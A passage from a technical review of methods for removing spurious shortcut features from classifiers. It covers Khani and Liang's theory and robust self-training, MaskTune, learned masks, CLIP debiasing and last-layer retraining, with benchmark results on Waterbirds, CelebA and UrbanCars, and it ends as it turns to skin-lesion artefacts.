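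Khani and Liang prove that this is always possible with at least four core features, unless y is a multiple of s. They also prove that removing s can raise the error even when the target and the spurious feature depend on different core features. If the test inputs also vary equally and independently in every direction, removing s never raises the error, but real images and sentences are unlikely to vary that evenly.

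### Deleting one shortcut at a time

When there are two spurious features, a loop that deletes one per round can make the model worse before making it better. Khani and Liang take true weights of [2, 2, 2] and two shortcuts, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example is [1, 0, 0], so both shortcuts equal 1 and y is 2. A model trained on all the features splits the required total weight of 2 evenly among z₁, s₁ and s₂, giving each 2/3. If the engineer deletes s₂, the total is split between z₁ and s₁, and the weight of s₁ rises to 1.

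| Inputs the model sees | Weight on s₁ | Implicit weight on z₂ (true value 2) | Implicit weight on z₃ (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
| z and s₁ | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| z only | none | 0 | 0 |

The error in the weight of z₂ rises from 4 to 5, then falls to 2. For a group whose members differ mainly in z₂, the first round of the loop makes predictions worse, and the second makes them better than they were originally. If the query budget runs out after one round, the engineer has a classifier that responds more strongly to s₁ than the original did. A rule that stops when accuracy drops could have the same result if the validation data come from that group.

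The general formula for the weight of shortcut i is

ŵᵢ = (θ*ᵀΠβⁱ − Σⱼ ŵⱼ βⁱᵀΠβʲ) / (1 + βⁱᵀΠβⁱ)

where the sum runs over the other shortcuts and βⁱ holds the weights that produce shortcut i. The sum measures how much of the work other shortcuts already do. If two shortcuts with positive weights tend to occur together in training, deleting one removes a positive term and the other's weight goes up. If they are unrelated in the training data, deletion leaves the other alone. In this model, an engineer who has flagged several correlated features would do better to suppress them in the same round. That doesn't help with a correlated shortcut the audit hasn't found yet, whose weight will rise unnoticed.

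### Experiments with small networks

Later theory moves beyond plain linear regression. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression (2025)* extends an analysis of regularised regression to non-linear models with many parameters, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model (2026)* studies how gradient training favours a shortcut. Khani and Liang tested their predictions on three datasets.

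The experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, used a two-layer network trained on 1,000 labelled images to recognise whether a person is wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person is wearing earrings. The last column of the table shows robust self-training, the paper's proposed remedy.

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings feature | Without it | After robust self-training |
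|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, so a tester could report it as a small failure or a large success, depending on which measure they used. Accuracy fell in the two groups where earrings and lipstick agree, which make up 68% of the photographs, and rose in the two where they disagree. Removing any useful shortcut would produce that pattern, so these figures alone don't confirm the explanation about uncovered directions.

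An experiment with more training data gives the theory better support. Khani and Liang paired handwritten digits and trained a network to identify the left one, giving it the right digit's label as the spurious feature. The two labels matched in 90% of pairs. With 1,000 labelled examples, removing the feature lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs. The gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts, because more examples cover more directions. The effect should therefore be smaller when fine-tuning on a large dataset than on a few hundred annotated images.

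The CelebA networks also showed a weak version of the two-shortcut effect. The researchers compared a network given both hair colour and earrings as extra features with one given only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy on the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Average accuracy when earrings took the least favourable value for each photograph fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

Unlike masking, these experiments left the photograph intact. The earrings feature was a separate yes-or-no input, so a network without it could still detect earrings from the pixels, which a mask would have hidden. The third experiment, on a linear classifier that detects toxic comments, was closer to masking. The researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Across the 17 terms, the largest gap in accuracy on non-toxic comments fell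 from 20.5 points to 1.8. But for comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones.

### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy lets the core model learn the full model's assumptions from unlabelled data. It has three steps:

1. Train the full model on the labelled examples, with the spurious feature included.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
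3. Train a new model without the spurious feature on the true labels and the generated ones together.

In the smallest example, the unlabelled inputs do vary in the second core feature, and the full model labels each one 2z₁ + a·z₂. A model trained on those labels learns the weights [2, a] directly from z. The researchers prove that, with more than d independent unlabelled examples, the new model's predictions match the full model's on every input where s = β*ᵀz. Changing s alone does not change the new model's prediction.

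With 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training recovered 0.7 of the one point lost on CelebA and all 0.6 points lost on the digit pairs. In theory, the new model should also copy the full model's mistakes, but its accuracy on the earrings-only group stayed at 58.7% rather than falling back to 33.3%. Khani and Liang welcome this departure from their theory, but their proof gives no reason to expect it in other settings.

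The copying could do harm in the skin archive. A classifier that relies on patches will tend to label patched lesions benign. If the unlabelled photographs came from a clinic where malignant lesions have patches too, the classifier would tend to mislabel those lesions, and the new model would learn from the wrong labels even with every patch masked.

Self-training helped less with the toxic comments, where accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic with one identity term and harmless with another. They also found biased labels, such as a comment marked toxic for stating that a user is gay. When the label really depends on the removed word, unlabelled data can't make up for the word's removal.

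### When the flagged feature has information of its own

Core features are often incomplete or noisy. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data (2020)* analyses a linear model in which some features cause the label and others are only correlated with it. If the causal features contain measurement error, training gives the correlated features some weight because they partly make up for the error.

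The two-cue example has this character, because the core cue C is right in only 80% of cases however much data the engineer collects. The uncorrected classifier follows the spurious cue S, so its accuracy is simply the rate q at which S agrees with the label in use, which was 90% in training. The masked classifier follows C. Masking therefore changes accuracy by

0.8 − q

and pays only if q falls below 80%.

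An engineer rarely knows q, but may be able to estimate how often the classifier will be used in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose S keeps its 90% agreement in most clinics and is random in a share p of cases. Then q = 0.9 − 0.4p, and masking improves accuracy once p exceeds a quarter. This threshold treats all errors as equally harmful. In the skin example, a missed cancer is more harmful than a false alarm, so masking could be worthwhile at a much smaller p.

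Worst-group accuracy does not depend on q. The uncorrected classifier scores 0% on the groups where S contradicts the label, and the masked classifier scores 80% on every group, whether the contradicting groups make up half of all cases or one in a thousand. Reporting only worst-group accuracy therefore favours masking even where masking makes most predictions worse.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

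A word can be essential to the label and still be a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the name "Spielberg" in a film review with the word "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing the director's name leaves the sentiment of the review unchanged. But "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and if a mask covers the "not", nobody can tell what the label should be.

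They formalise the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

A director's name has low PN and low PS, which makes it irrelevant. Negation has high PN but low PS, because its effect on the meaning depends on the other words. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious to the extent that its PS falls short of 1, and concede that this makes almost every word spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance (2022)* contrasts two similar positions: that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, and that correlations with a direct causal explanation are exempt.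 PN is the more useful quantity for masking. Negation is a core feature by the definition of the task, even though the classifier uses it too crudely, so a judge who flags it because it can't settle the label alone is wrongly relying on PS.

Joshi and colleagues removed an irrelevant feature and a necessary one from a language model's internal representation. Their method repeatedly fits a linear classifier for the feature and projects out the direction it finds, much as projective ClArC does with an artefact. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the training sentences, and removing it did not significantly affect task accuracy. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words that the two sentences in a pair have in common. By about 300 rounds, the method had largely removed it, and accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs where the first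 sentence does not imply the second.

The exclamation marks serve as a control, since the same procedure left accuracy intact when the feature was irrelevant. They are an easy control, though, because nothing else in a sentence depends on marks added to its end, while a director's name may be correlated with genre, period and style.

Their results also complicate the re-audit. After the researchers balanced the training data, the exclamation marks became much harder to recover from the model's representation, and their score fell from 47.6 to 10.2. Word overlap stayed about as easy to recover as before, at 3.6 against 3.5. A model that handles "not good" correctly must represent the "not" somewhere, so finding a necessary feature after fine-tuning does not mean that the fine-tuning failed. Testers should check whether the model takes account of the surrounding words. The result of that check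 also depends on the test set. A large language model fine-tuned on standard inference data scored 93.6% on pairs from that data with high word overlap but no implication, and 56.2% on such pairs from HANS. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in training, so the shortcut does not explain the whole difference.

### Backgrounds as context

Image backgrounds are harder to classify as irrelevant or necessary. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on ordinary photographs needed the original background for about 35% of the test images, which it classified correctly at first but got wrong when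 the researchers pasted the object onto a random background.

That figure probably overstates how much the network needs the original background. A random background usually comes from a different class, so the network may have failed because the new background misled it rather than because it lacked the original one. The researchers also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class.

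Training on objects with randomly assigned backgrounds, which removes the correlation without masking anything, raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues don't treat this simply as a repair, because people also use context, and a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Among existing networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their accuracy on mismatched images improved faster. This suggests that a network can use context more while being misled by it less, which is impossible if the background is masked.

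### Keeping the feature and relearning how to use it

If a feature is informative in every setting but its relation to the label varies, an engineer can keep it and adjust its weight in each new setting. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this without labels from the new setting. It calls a feature stable if its relation to the label is the same in every setting, and unstable otherwise. The method uses predictions from the stable features as provisional labels, learns from these how the unstable features relate to the label in the new setting, and then predicts from both kinds of feature together.

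In the two-cue example, suppose that C still agrees with the label 80% of the time in a new clinic, but S now agrees only 10% of the time. The engineer doesn't know this and has only unlabelled cases. Using C itself as the provisional label keeps the arithmetic simple. Among cases with S = +1, the true label is +1 in 10%, so C is +1 in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of them. The engineer can observe that figure and correct it for C's known error rate:

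(0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1

This recovers the true 10%. The general formula is the same, with the provisional labels' accuracy on each class replacing the two values of 0.8. The method then adds the log-odds from the two cues and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which are zero here. If both cues are +1, the label has a 0.31 probability of being +1, so the classifier now predicts the opposite of S. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 80% for the masked classifier and 10% for the uncorrected one.

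Eastwood and colleagues obtained almost the same figures on synthetic data with a stable cue that is right 75% of the time. Standard training scored 9.9%, their stable predictor 74.7% and the adapted version 89.2%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

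The guarantee requires the stable features to be informative, their probabilities to be accurate, and the stable and unstable features to be independent of each other among examples with the same label. To see why independence is needed, suppose a stable and an unstable feature are each 0 or 1 at random. The stable feature predicts the label equally well whether the label is the product of the two features or the stable feature times one minus the unstable one. The unstable feature has opposite meanings in these two cases, but unlabelled data is the same in both. Negation combines with other words in a similar way, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method still reached 88.6% on one synthetic dataset that violates the independence condition.

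Adaptation requires a classifier that doesn't depend on the shortcut, and masking is one way to get such a classifier. An engineer could mask the feature first and then decide for each setting whether to restore it.

### The worst-case argument for removal

The strongest argument for removing the feature anyway concerns single cases. Adaptation depends on how a feature behaves on average in a new setting, and does nothing for the one malignant lesion that happens to have a patch beside it. Khani and Liang define the robust error of a model as its average error when, for every example, someone sets s to the most damaging value in an allowed range 𝒮:

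RobustError(M) = E[max over s′ in 𝒮 of loss(y, M(z, s′))]

Their Proposition 2 states that, in the linear setting, the core model's robust error is never higher than the full model's. In the smallest example, the full model predicts z₁ + s and the core model predicts 2z₁, so the two predictions are identical when s = z₁. The most damaging value of s is at least as bad for the full model as s = z₁, so the full model's worst-case error is at least as high as the core model's ordinary error. The core model ignores s, so its worst-case error is the same as its ordinary error.

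In the experiments, when the spurious feature was set to its worst value, the full model's accuracy fell to 66.7% on CelebA, 47.3% on the digit pairs and 74.9% on the toxic comments. The core models stayed at 82.5%, 92.1% and 89.0%. Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by about one point or less and raised worst-case accuracy by 14 to 45 points.

The proof assumes that s can take any value that the size of the inputs allows. The result can reverse if the range is narrower. Let a = 2 and z = [1, 1], so that s is 3 and y is 4. The core model predicts 2. If s can only vary between 2.5 and 3.5, the full model's prediction stays between 3.5 and 4.5, and its worst error is a quarter of the core model's. A scanner that changes brightness by a few percent is closer to this case than a patch that may or may not be there.

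The proposition also covers only the feature that the engineer removed. The weights of other shortcuts can rise, and if the mask is incomplete, the network may still detect the feature from the surrounding pixels. Finally, the definition holds y fixed while s changes. This is right for a patch, which can't turn a malignant lesion into a benign one, but wrong for the word "not", because changing that word changes the correct answer.

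## Benchmark experiments with known shortcuts

Whether suppressing a shortcut helps depends on how the shortcut relates to the label, both in training and when the model is used. In a benchmark, the experimenters know both relationships. They build or choose a dataset with a known shortcut and record its value for every test image. They can then measure accuracy on the images where the shortcut points to the wrong class, without relying on anyone's judgment of a heatmap.

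### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

The Waterbirds dataset combines birds cut out of one photo collection with land or water scenes from another. In the usual version, the scene matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images.

Researchers more often use CelebA, the source of the lipstick photographs in Khani and Liang's experiment, to test whether a classifier can identify blond hair. Gender is the shortcut, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs (0.85%) show blond men. This correlation was already in the photographs, and the signs of gender are spread across the face rather than confined to a separate region.

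In UrbanCars, a dataset introduced by Zhiheng Li and colleagues in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a classifier sorts vehicles into two types, and two shortcuts predict the type: the background and an object next to the vehicle. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that correcting one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. UrbanCars can reveal this because a test picture may contradict either shortcut or both.

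### MaskTune: masking whatever the classifier used most

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, left the judge out of the loop altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way.
2. For each training image, compute a heatmap with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the class that the classifier predicts, even if the prediction is wrong.
3. Take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in that heatmap, and set every pixel above μ + 2σ to zero.
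4. Fine-tune the classifier on the masked images for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a low learning rate, such as the last rate used in step 1.

The masked image is

x̂ = 1[A ≤ μ + 2σ] ⊙ x

where A is the heatmap, enlarged to the size of the image, and the bracketed term is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Cut-offs at μ or μ + σ removed a large part of the image, and μ + 3σ removed hardly anything. Longer fine-tuning or a higher learning rate made the network forget useful features from the first step.

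The mask hides whatever the classifier uses to recognise cows, whether that is the grass or the head, without checking if the region is relevant. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues think hiding the head is useful too, since a network that also learns skin texture can recognise a cow whose head is out of view.

MaskTune therefore aims to make the classifier use additional features, which doesn't necessarily make it stop using the old ones. In the two-cue example, the classifier still followed S after fine-tuning with S masked. The paper's first proposition doesn't rule this out. Under that proposition, if training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, and the fine-tuned model also fits the data, then the fine-tuned model is at least as complex as the original. This follows directly from the original being the simplest model that fits, and a more complex model could just as well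 have learned a second shortcut.

### Digits with one patch and with two

The first test used handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In training, a small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. The biased test set reversed this, with a square on every high digit and none on the low ones. MaskTune scored 98.3% on the biased set and 98.5% on ordinary digits. When the researchers masked a randomly placed window of random size instead, the scores were 59.1% and 91.0%. The position of the mask matters, but random windows often miss the corner, so the square was still visible in many of the training images in that comparison.

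Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues then added a second coloured patch and repeated the masking, keeping the earlier masks in one version and replacing them with each new mask in the other. Standard training scored 18.6% on the biased test set.

| Rounds of masking | Masks accumulate: biased test | Masks accumulate: ordinary digits | Masks replaced: biased test | Masks replaced: ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
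| 1 | 24.7% | 59.9% | 28.1% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.6% | 30.7% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 24.9% | 58.8% |

One round of masking barely helped, presumably because the network could still use the other patch. Adding a second mask to the first left only the digit. When each new mask replaced the previous one, accuracy never exceeded 31%, as expected from the alternation in the two-cue example. An engineer who tried only one round might well conclude that masking doesn't work.

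Accuracy rose slightly in the third round, which is odd. If the first two masks had already covered both patches, the third must have fallen largely on the digits themselves, which are core features. A digit is probably recognisable from several of its strokes, so hiding one stroke during training does little harm. The researchers suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the training data because no useful features are left. By then the masks would also have covered the core features, so this rule relies on the task having plenty of them to spare.

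A corner patch is also the easiest kind of shortcut to mask. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran MaskTune on digits coloured red or green, with colour as the shortcut, so any mask that hid the colour also hid the strokes. Worst-group accuracy was 2.2% and average accuracy was 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have tuned MaskTune carefully, but the result is expected when the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, as some cameras and medical devices produce, there is no distinct region to mask.

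### What MaskTune gained and lost on photographs

On CelebA, MaskTune had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for standard training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 91.3% compared with 95.6%. If blond men are the worst group and are as rare in the test set as in training, then in every 1,000 photographs MaskTune classifies about 3 more blond men correctly than standard training does, and about 46 more other people incorrectly. The figures for standard training come from an earlier paper, so differences in how the two networks were trained could explain some of the gap.

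MaskTune used no group labels at any stage, and its 78.0% is more impressive when compared with other methods that also used none. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It scored 81.1% when its users chose the settings using group labels on the validation data, and 40.6% when they chose them without those labels.

Before testing MaskTune on Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues repaired the dataset, in which some backgrounds already contained birds and some landbirds had the wrong label. On the repaired data, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, where earlier work had reported 60%. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy to 86.4% and lowered average accuracy from 94.0% to 93.0%. The repair may therefore have raised worst-group accuracy more than the masking did. The repair also makes later comparisons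 unreliable, because several papers list MaskTune's 86.4% beside a standard-training score of 72.6% that doesn't come from the repaired data.

Another test used the nine-class ImageNet images of Xiao and colleagues, with objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6% on random backgrounds and from 89.8% to 91.1% on backgrounds from other images of the correct class. The gap between the two, which measures how much a misleading background hurts, narrowed only from 14.2 points to 12.5, so most of the reliance on backgrounds remained.

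The researchers also tested whether masking does harm when there is no known shortcut. On the full ImageNet collection, accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. Some classes must have got worse, but the researchers list only classes that improved, including "projectile, missile" (25% to 80%), "crane" (44% to 82%), "skunk" (49% to 69%) and "coffeepot" (48% to 64%). ImageNet has 1,000 equally large test classes, so these four gains add 0.13 points to overall accuracy, and the other 996 classes lost an average of 0.78 points. Some of the large gains may be swaps between similar labels, as ImageNet has a separate class called "missile".

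One way to use MaskTune is to keep both classifiers instead of choosing between them. The engineer multiplies their probabilities for each class and accepts a prediction only if the product exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a person. In the noiseless linear setting that Khani and Liang studied, the two models agree exactly when the masked feature relates to the others as it did in training. In their smallest example, the two models predicted 5 and 2 for one input, so the combined system would send that input to a person. On CIFAR-10, the error was 9.0% when the system answered every case and 4.7% when it answered 90% of them, about the same as the best competing method.

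### Masks that the network learns

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, trained the network to select what to keep, instead of hiding what a trained network used most. Small added modules produce a mask of zeros and ones over the positions in the network's internal feature maps, and the classifier receives only the positions marked 1. The modules learn from the ordinary classification error. On the harder datasets, an extra penalty gradually reduces the share of positions kept from 100% to 25% or 35%.

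On the standard Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 92.7% with the best of four settings. On a version where every training bird appears against its matching background, it rose from 39.6% to 78.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, did not fall.

It is unclear why the network keeps the bird in the second version, where the background predicts the correct label for every training image. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to select features will keep those that generalise best. A simpler possibility is that a limit on area favours the bird because it is more compact than the landscape. In that case, AIM would be less useful against a small, compact artefact such as the coloured patch beside a skin lesion.

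Their results also show that heatmaps and accuracy are only loosely connected. In one setting, worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds dataset rose by 9 points while the share of the heatmap that fell on the bird dropped from 68.3% to 63.0%.

### Two shortcuts in the same photograph

Mertia and colleagues studied methods that correct CLIP, a large pretrained network, without retraining it. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding), which a linear classifier takes as input. The methods prompt a language model to list features that are likely to be spurious for the given classes, convert its answers into directions in the embedding space, and remove those directions. This is close to projective ClArC, but the directions come from text instead of labelled images.

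On UrbanCars, all three methods did worse than no correction. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the corrected embeddings. The last column gives accuracy on the worst group among pictures where both shortcuts are misleading.

| Method | Overall | Background misleads (worst group) | Object misleads (worst group) | Both mislead (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
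| RoboShot | 72.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 8.1% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% | 11.3% |
| PRISM, given the true shortcuts | 67.9% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, given the true shortcuts | 76.6% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 21.0% |

The scores in the last column are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the group has only 62 pictures. If so, PRISM classified 2 of them correctly and the uncorrected classifier 24, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

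A language model can predict that certain vehicles appear against certain backgrounds, but not the second shortcut, which exists only because the dataset's makers added it. Poor predictions are part of the problem, since PRISM and PRISM-mini both improved when the researchers supplied the true shortcuts. Even then, both did worse than using no correction.

Mertia and colleagues attribute the remainder to the angle between the two shortcut directions, whose cosine similarity is 0.58. They argue that removing one leaves part of the other, and the classifier then relies more on what is left. This can't be a complete explanation, because a joint projection like the one Bareeva and colleagues give for several artefacts removes both directions completely, whatever the angle between them. And if the classifier had only moved from one shortcut to the other, accuracy should have held up on pictures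 where the first one misleads, but it fell on both kinds of picture for every method. Signal loss fits this pattern at least as well, and Mertia and colleagues themselves suggest that removing several directions can also remove class information.

The same approach sometimes works when there is only one shortcut. PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7% on a dataset of actions that usually appear in the same kinds of places, and from 78.0% to 83.2% on an age-classification dataset with a demographic shortcut. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%.

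The researchers' own method finds pairs of training pictures that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings, without specifying any feature. Among all cross-class pairs in UrbanCars, 18.1% share at least one shortcut, but among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do. The method learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar pictures of the same class together. Accuracy on pictures where both shortcuts are misleading rose to 81.2%, and overall accuracy rose to 90.6%. The gain in overall accuracy shows that the embeddings already contained enough information about the vehicles, which the other methods had failed to use or had discarded.

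### Correcting the classifier without deleting anything

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson made the same point about ordinary networks in 2022. According to the summary in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they found that a network that relies on a shortcut often still represents the core features well enough for the task. The fault lies mainly in the last layer, which combines the features into a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on data with balanced groups.

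The two-cue example shows why retraining the last layer on balanced data can work. Suppose the early layers pass on both C and S, and the last layer gives them weights of 0.28 and 0.67. In balanced data, S is unrelated to both the label and C, so least squares gives weights of 0.60 and 0, the same as if S had been deleted. But S is still in the representation, so an engineer can retrain the layer to use it if it later becomes useful. If the early layers had never learned C, retraining the last layer could not make the model use it.

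Li and colleagues collected scores for the main alternatives, each as worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Method | What it changes | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | None | 72.6 / 97.3 | 47.2 / 95.6 |
| MaskTune | Pixels | None | 86.4 / 93.0 (repaired data) | 78.0 / 91.3 |
| JTT | Weight of each example | Validation | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
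| Group DRO | Weight of each group | Training and validation | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| DFR | Last layer | Validation | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

On CelebA, MaskTune and DFR have the same average accuracy, 91.3%, although DFR deletes nothing. Much of MaskTune's 4.3-point fall may therefore come from no longer using gender to predict hair colour, rather than from losing useful signal. DFR's worst-group accuracy is 10 points higher, so MaskTune either still relied on gender or lost some information about hair.

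The comparison is not quite fair to MaskTune, since DFR requires labels identifying which validation photographs show blond men. But reweighting needs counterexamples, so it cannot help when every background in the Waterbirds training set matches the bird, as in the version on which AIM gained 38 points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also point out that if JTT's first model makes few mistakes on the training data, its second model has little to learn from.

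### Combining suppression with reweighting

Several recent methods both suppress features inside the network and rebalance the examples. Their ablations (tests with one component switched off) show how much each part contributes.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). NSF starts from a frozen network and looks within each class for outliers, which are examples whose features lie closer to another class's average. If the shortcut is strong, these tend to be the exceptions to it, such as waterbirds on land. NSF computes a new average for each class, counting outliers and typical examples equally, then fits one scaling factor per feature to move all the examples towards the new averages. Features that separate outliers from typical examples get small factors, which down-weights them. Finally, NSF trains a new last layer on equal numbers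 of outliers and typical examples.

On Waterbirds, the original classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Rebalancing alone raised it to 86.9%, suppressing features by scaling alone raised it to 87.9%, and combining the two raised it to 91.4%, 4.5 points above rebalancing alone. When the researchers fitted the scaling factors to randomly chosen examples instead of outliers, the method suppressed the wrong features. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, and worst-group accuracy rose only slightly, to 74.0%.

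These gains may come partly from the choice of data. NSF fits its scaling factors on the validation images, which in Waterbirds show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. The 72.6% baseline is the original classifier's score, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of more balanced data.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* presents CHORD, the same group's next method. CHORD also uses other pretrained networks to find candidate outliers, because a shortcut may be easier to detect in their features. It accepts a candidate only if the example is also an outlier in the network being repaired and scaling moves it back towards its own class. The scaling still comes from that network's features. CHORD then gives the accepted examples more weight when it retrains the last layer.

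CHORD used no group labels and reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above DFR on both. The CelebA result is more convincing because the validation photographs there have the same imbalance as the training set. CHORD's score on CelebA fell to 84.3% without the other networks, and to 75.3% when random proposals replaced theirs. Li and colleagues also swapped the two features, training a classifier for gender with hair colour as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.0% with the same settings, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one feature being inherently easier to suppress than the other.

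Zhao and colleagues' cross-projection debiasing infers the shortcut from a generative model. The model splits each image into concepts, such as gender or background, and a simple classifier learns the task from those concepts. The concepts that influence it most in both classes become the suspected shortcuts. As in MaskTune, influence alone decides. The method then trains two branches on top of a frozen vision transformer, one to predict the class and one to predict the shortcut, and removes from each branch the directions that the other one uses:

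h̃ = (I − BBᵀ)h

Here h is the feature vector of the class branch, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the weights of the shortcut classifier. The shortcut branch gets the same treatment with the roles reversed. Group DRO balances the inferred groups during training.

| Components (worst-group accuracy) | Waterbirds | CelebA | Cats and dogs | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
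| Standard training | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| Inferred groups | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
| Inferred groups and projection | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Inferred groups and a second set of groups | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| All components | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

The cat and dog images come from MetaShift, where the shortcut is whether the animal is indoors. The second set of groups comes from XRM, another method for inferring groups without labels. Most of the improvement came from regrouping the examples. When Zhao and colleagues added projection to the first set of groups alone, it helped on two datasets and hurt on two, and most of these changes were within the variation between runs. With both sets of groups, projection added 0.6 to 3.9 points.

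The full method's 91.8% on CelebA is higher than CHORD's score, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues used a different network, and they picked the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Picking models this way normally requires group labels, which can make a large difference, as JTT's fall from 81.1% to 40.6% without them shows.

They also measured how errors in flagging the shortcut affect accuracy. Using the projection with a single set of groups, they replaced the inferred shortcut labels with random ones and then with the true ones. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with inferred labels and 90.4% with true labels. On CelebA the figures were 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8%. Inferred labels worked nearly as well as true labels on CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, but were about 7 points worse on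 Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background.

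## Medical images with real artefacts

Benchmarks come with a known shortcut, but researchers using a medical archive must first find the artefact in images that hospitals collected for other purposes. They must then make test images that show whether the classifier depends on it. Pahde and colleagues did both in 2023, using 25,331 ISIC photographs of skin lesions in eight classes and 12,611 X-rays of children's hands in five age ranges. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each collection.

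### From heatmaps to masks

The two audit methods are spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps, and concept relevance propagation (CRP), which inspects the network's internal concepts. In the skin photographs, the audits revealed band-aids, rulers and ink from skin markers (pens dermatologists use to draw on skin).

To locate an artefact, the software fits a CAV h and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the activations a(x) of an image:

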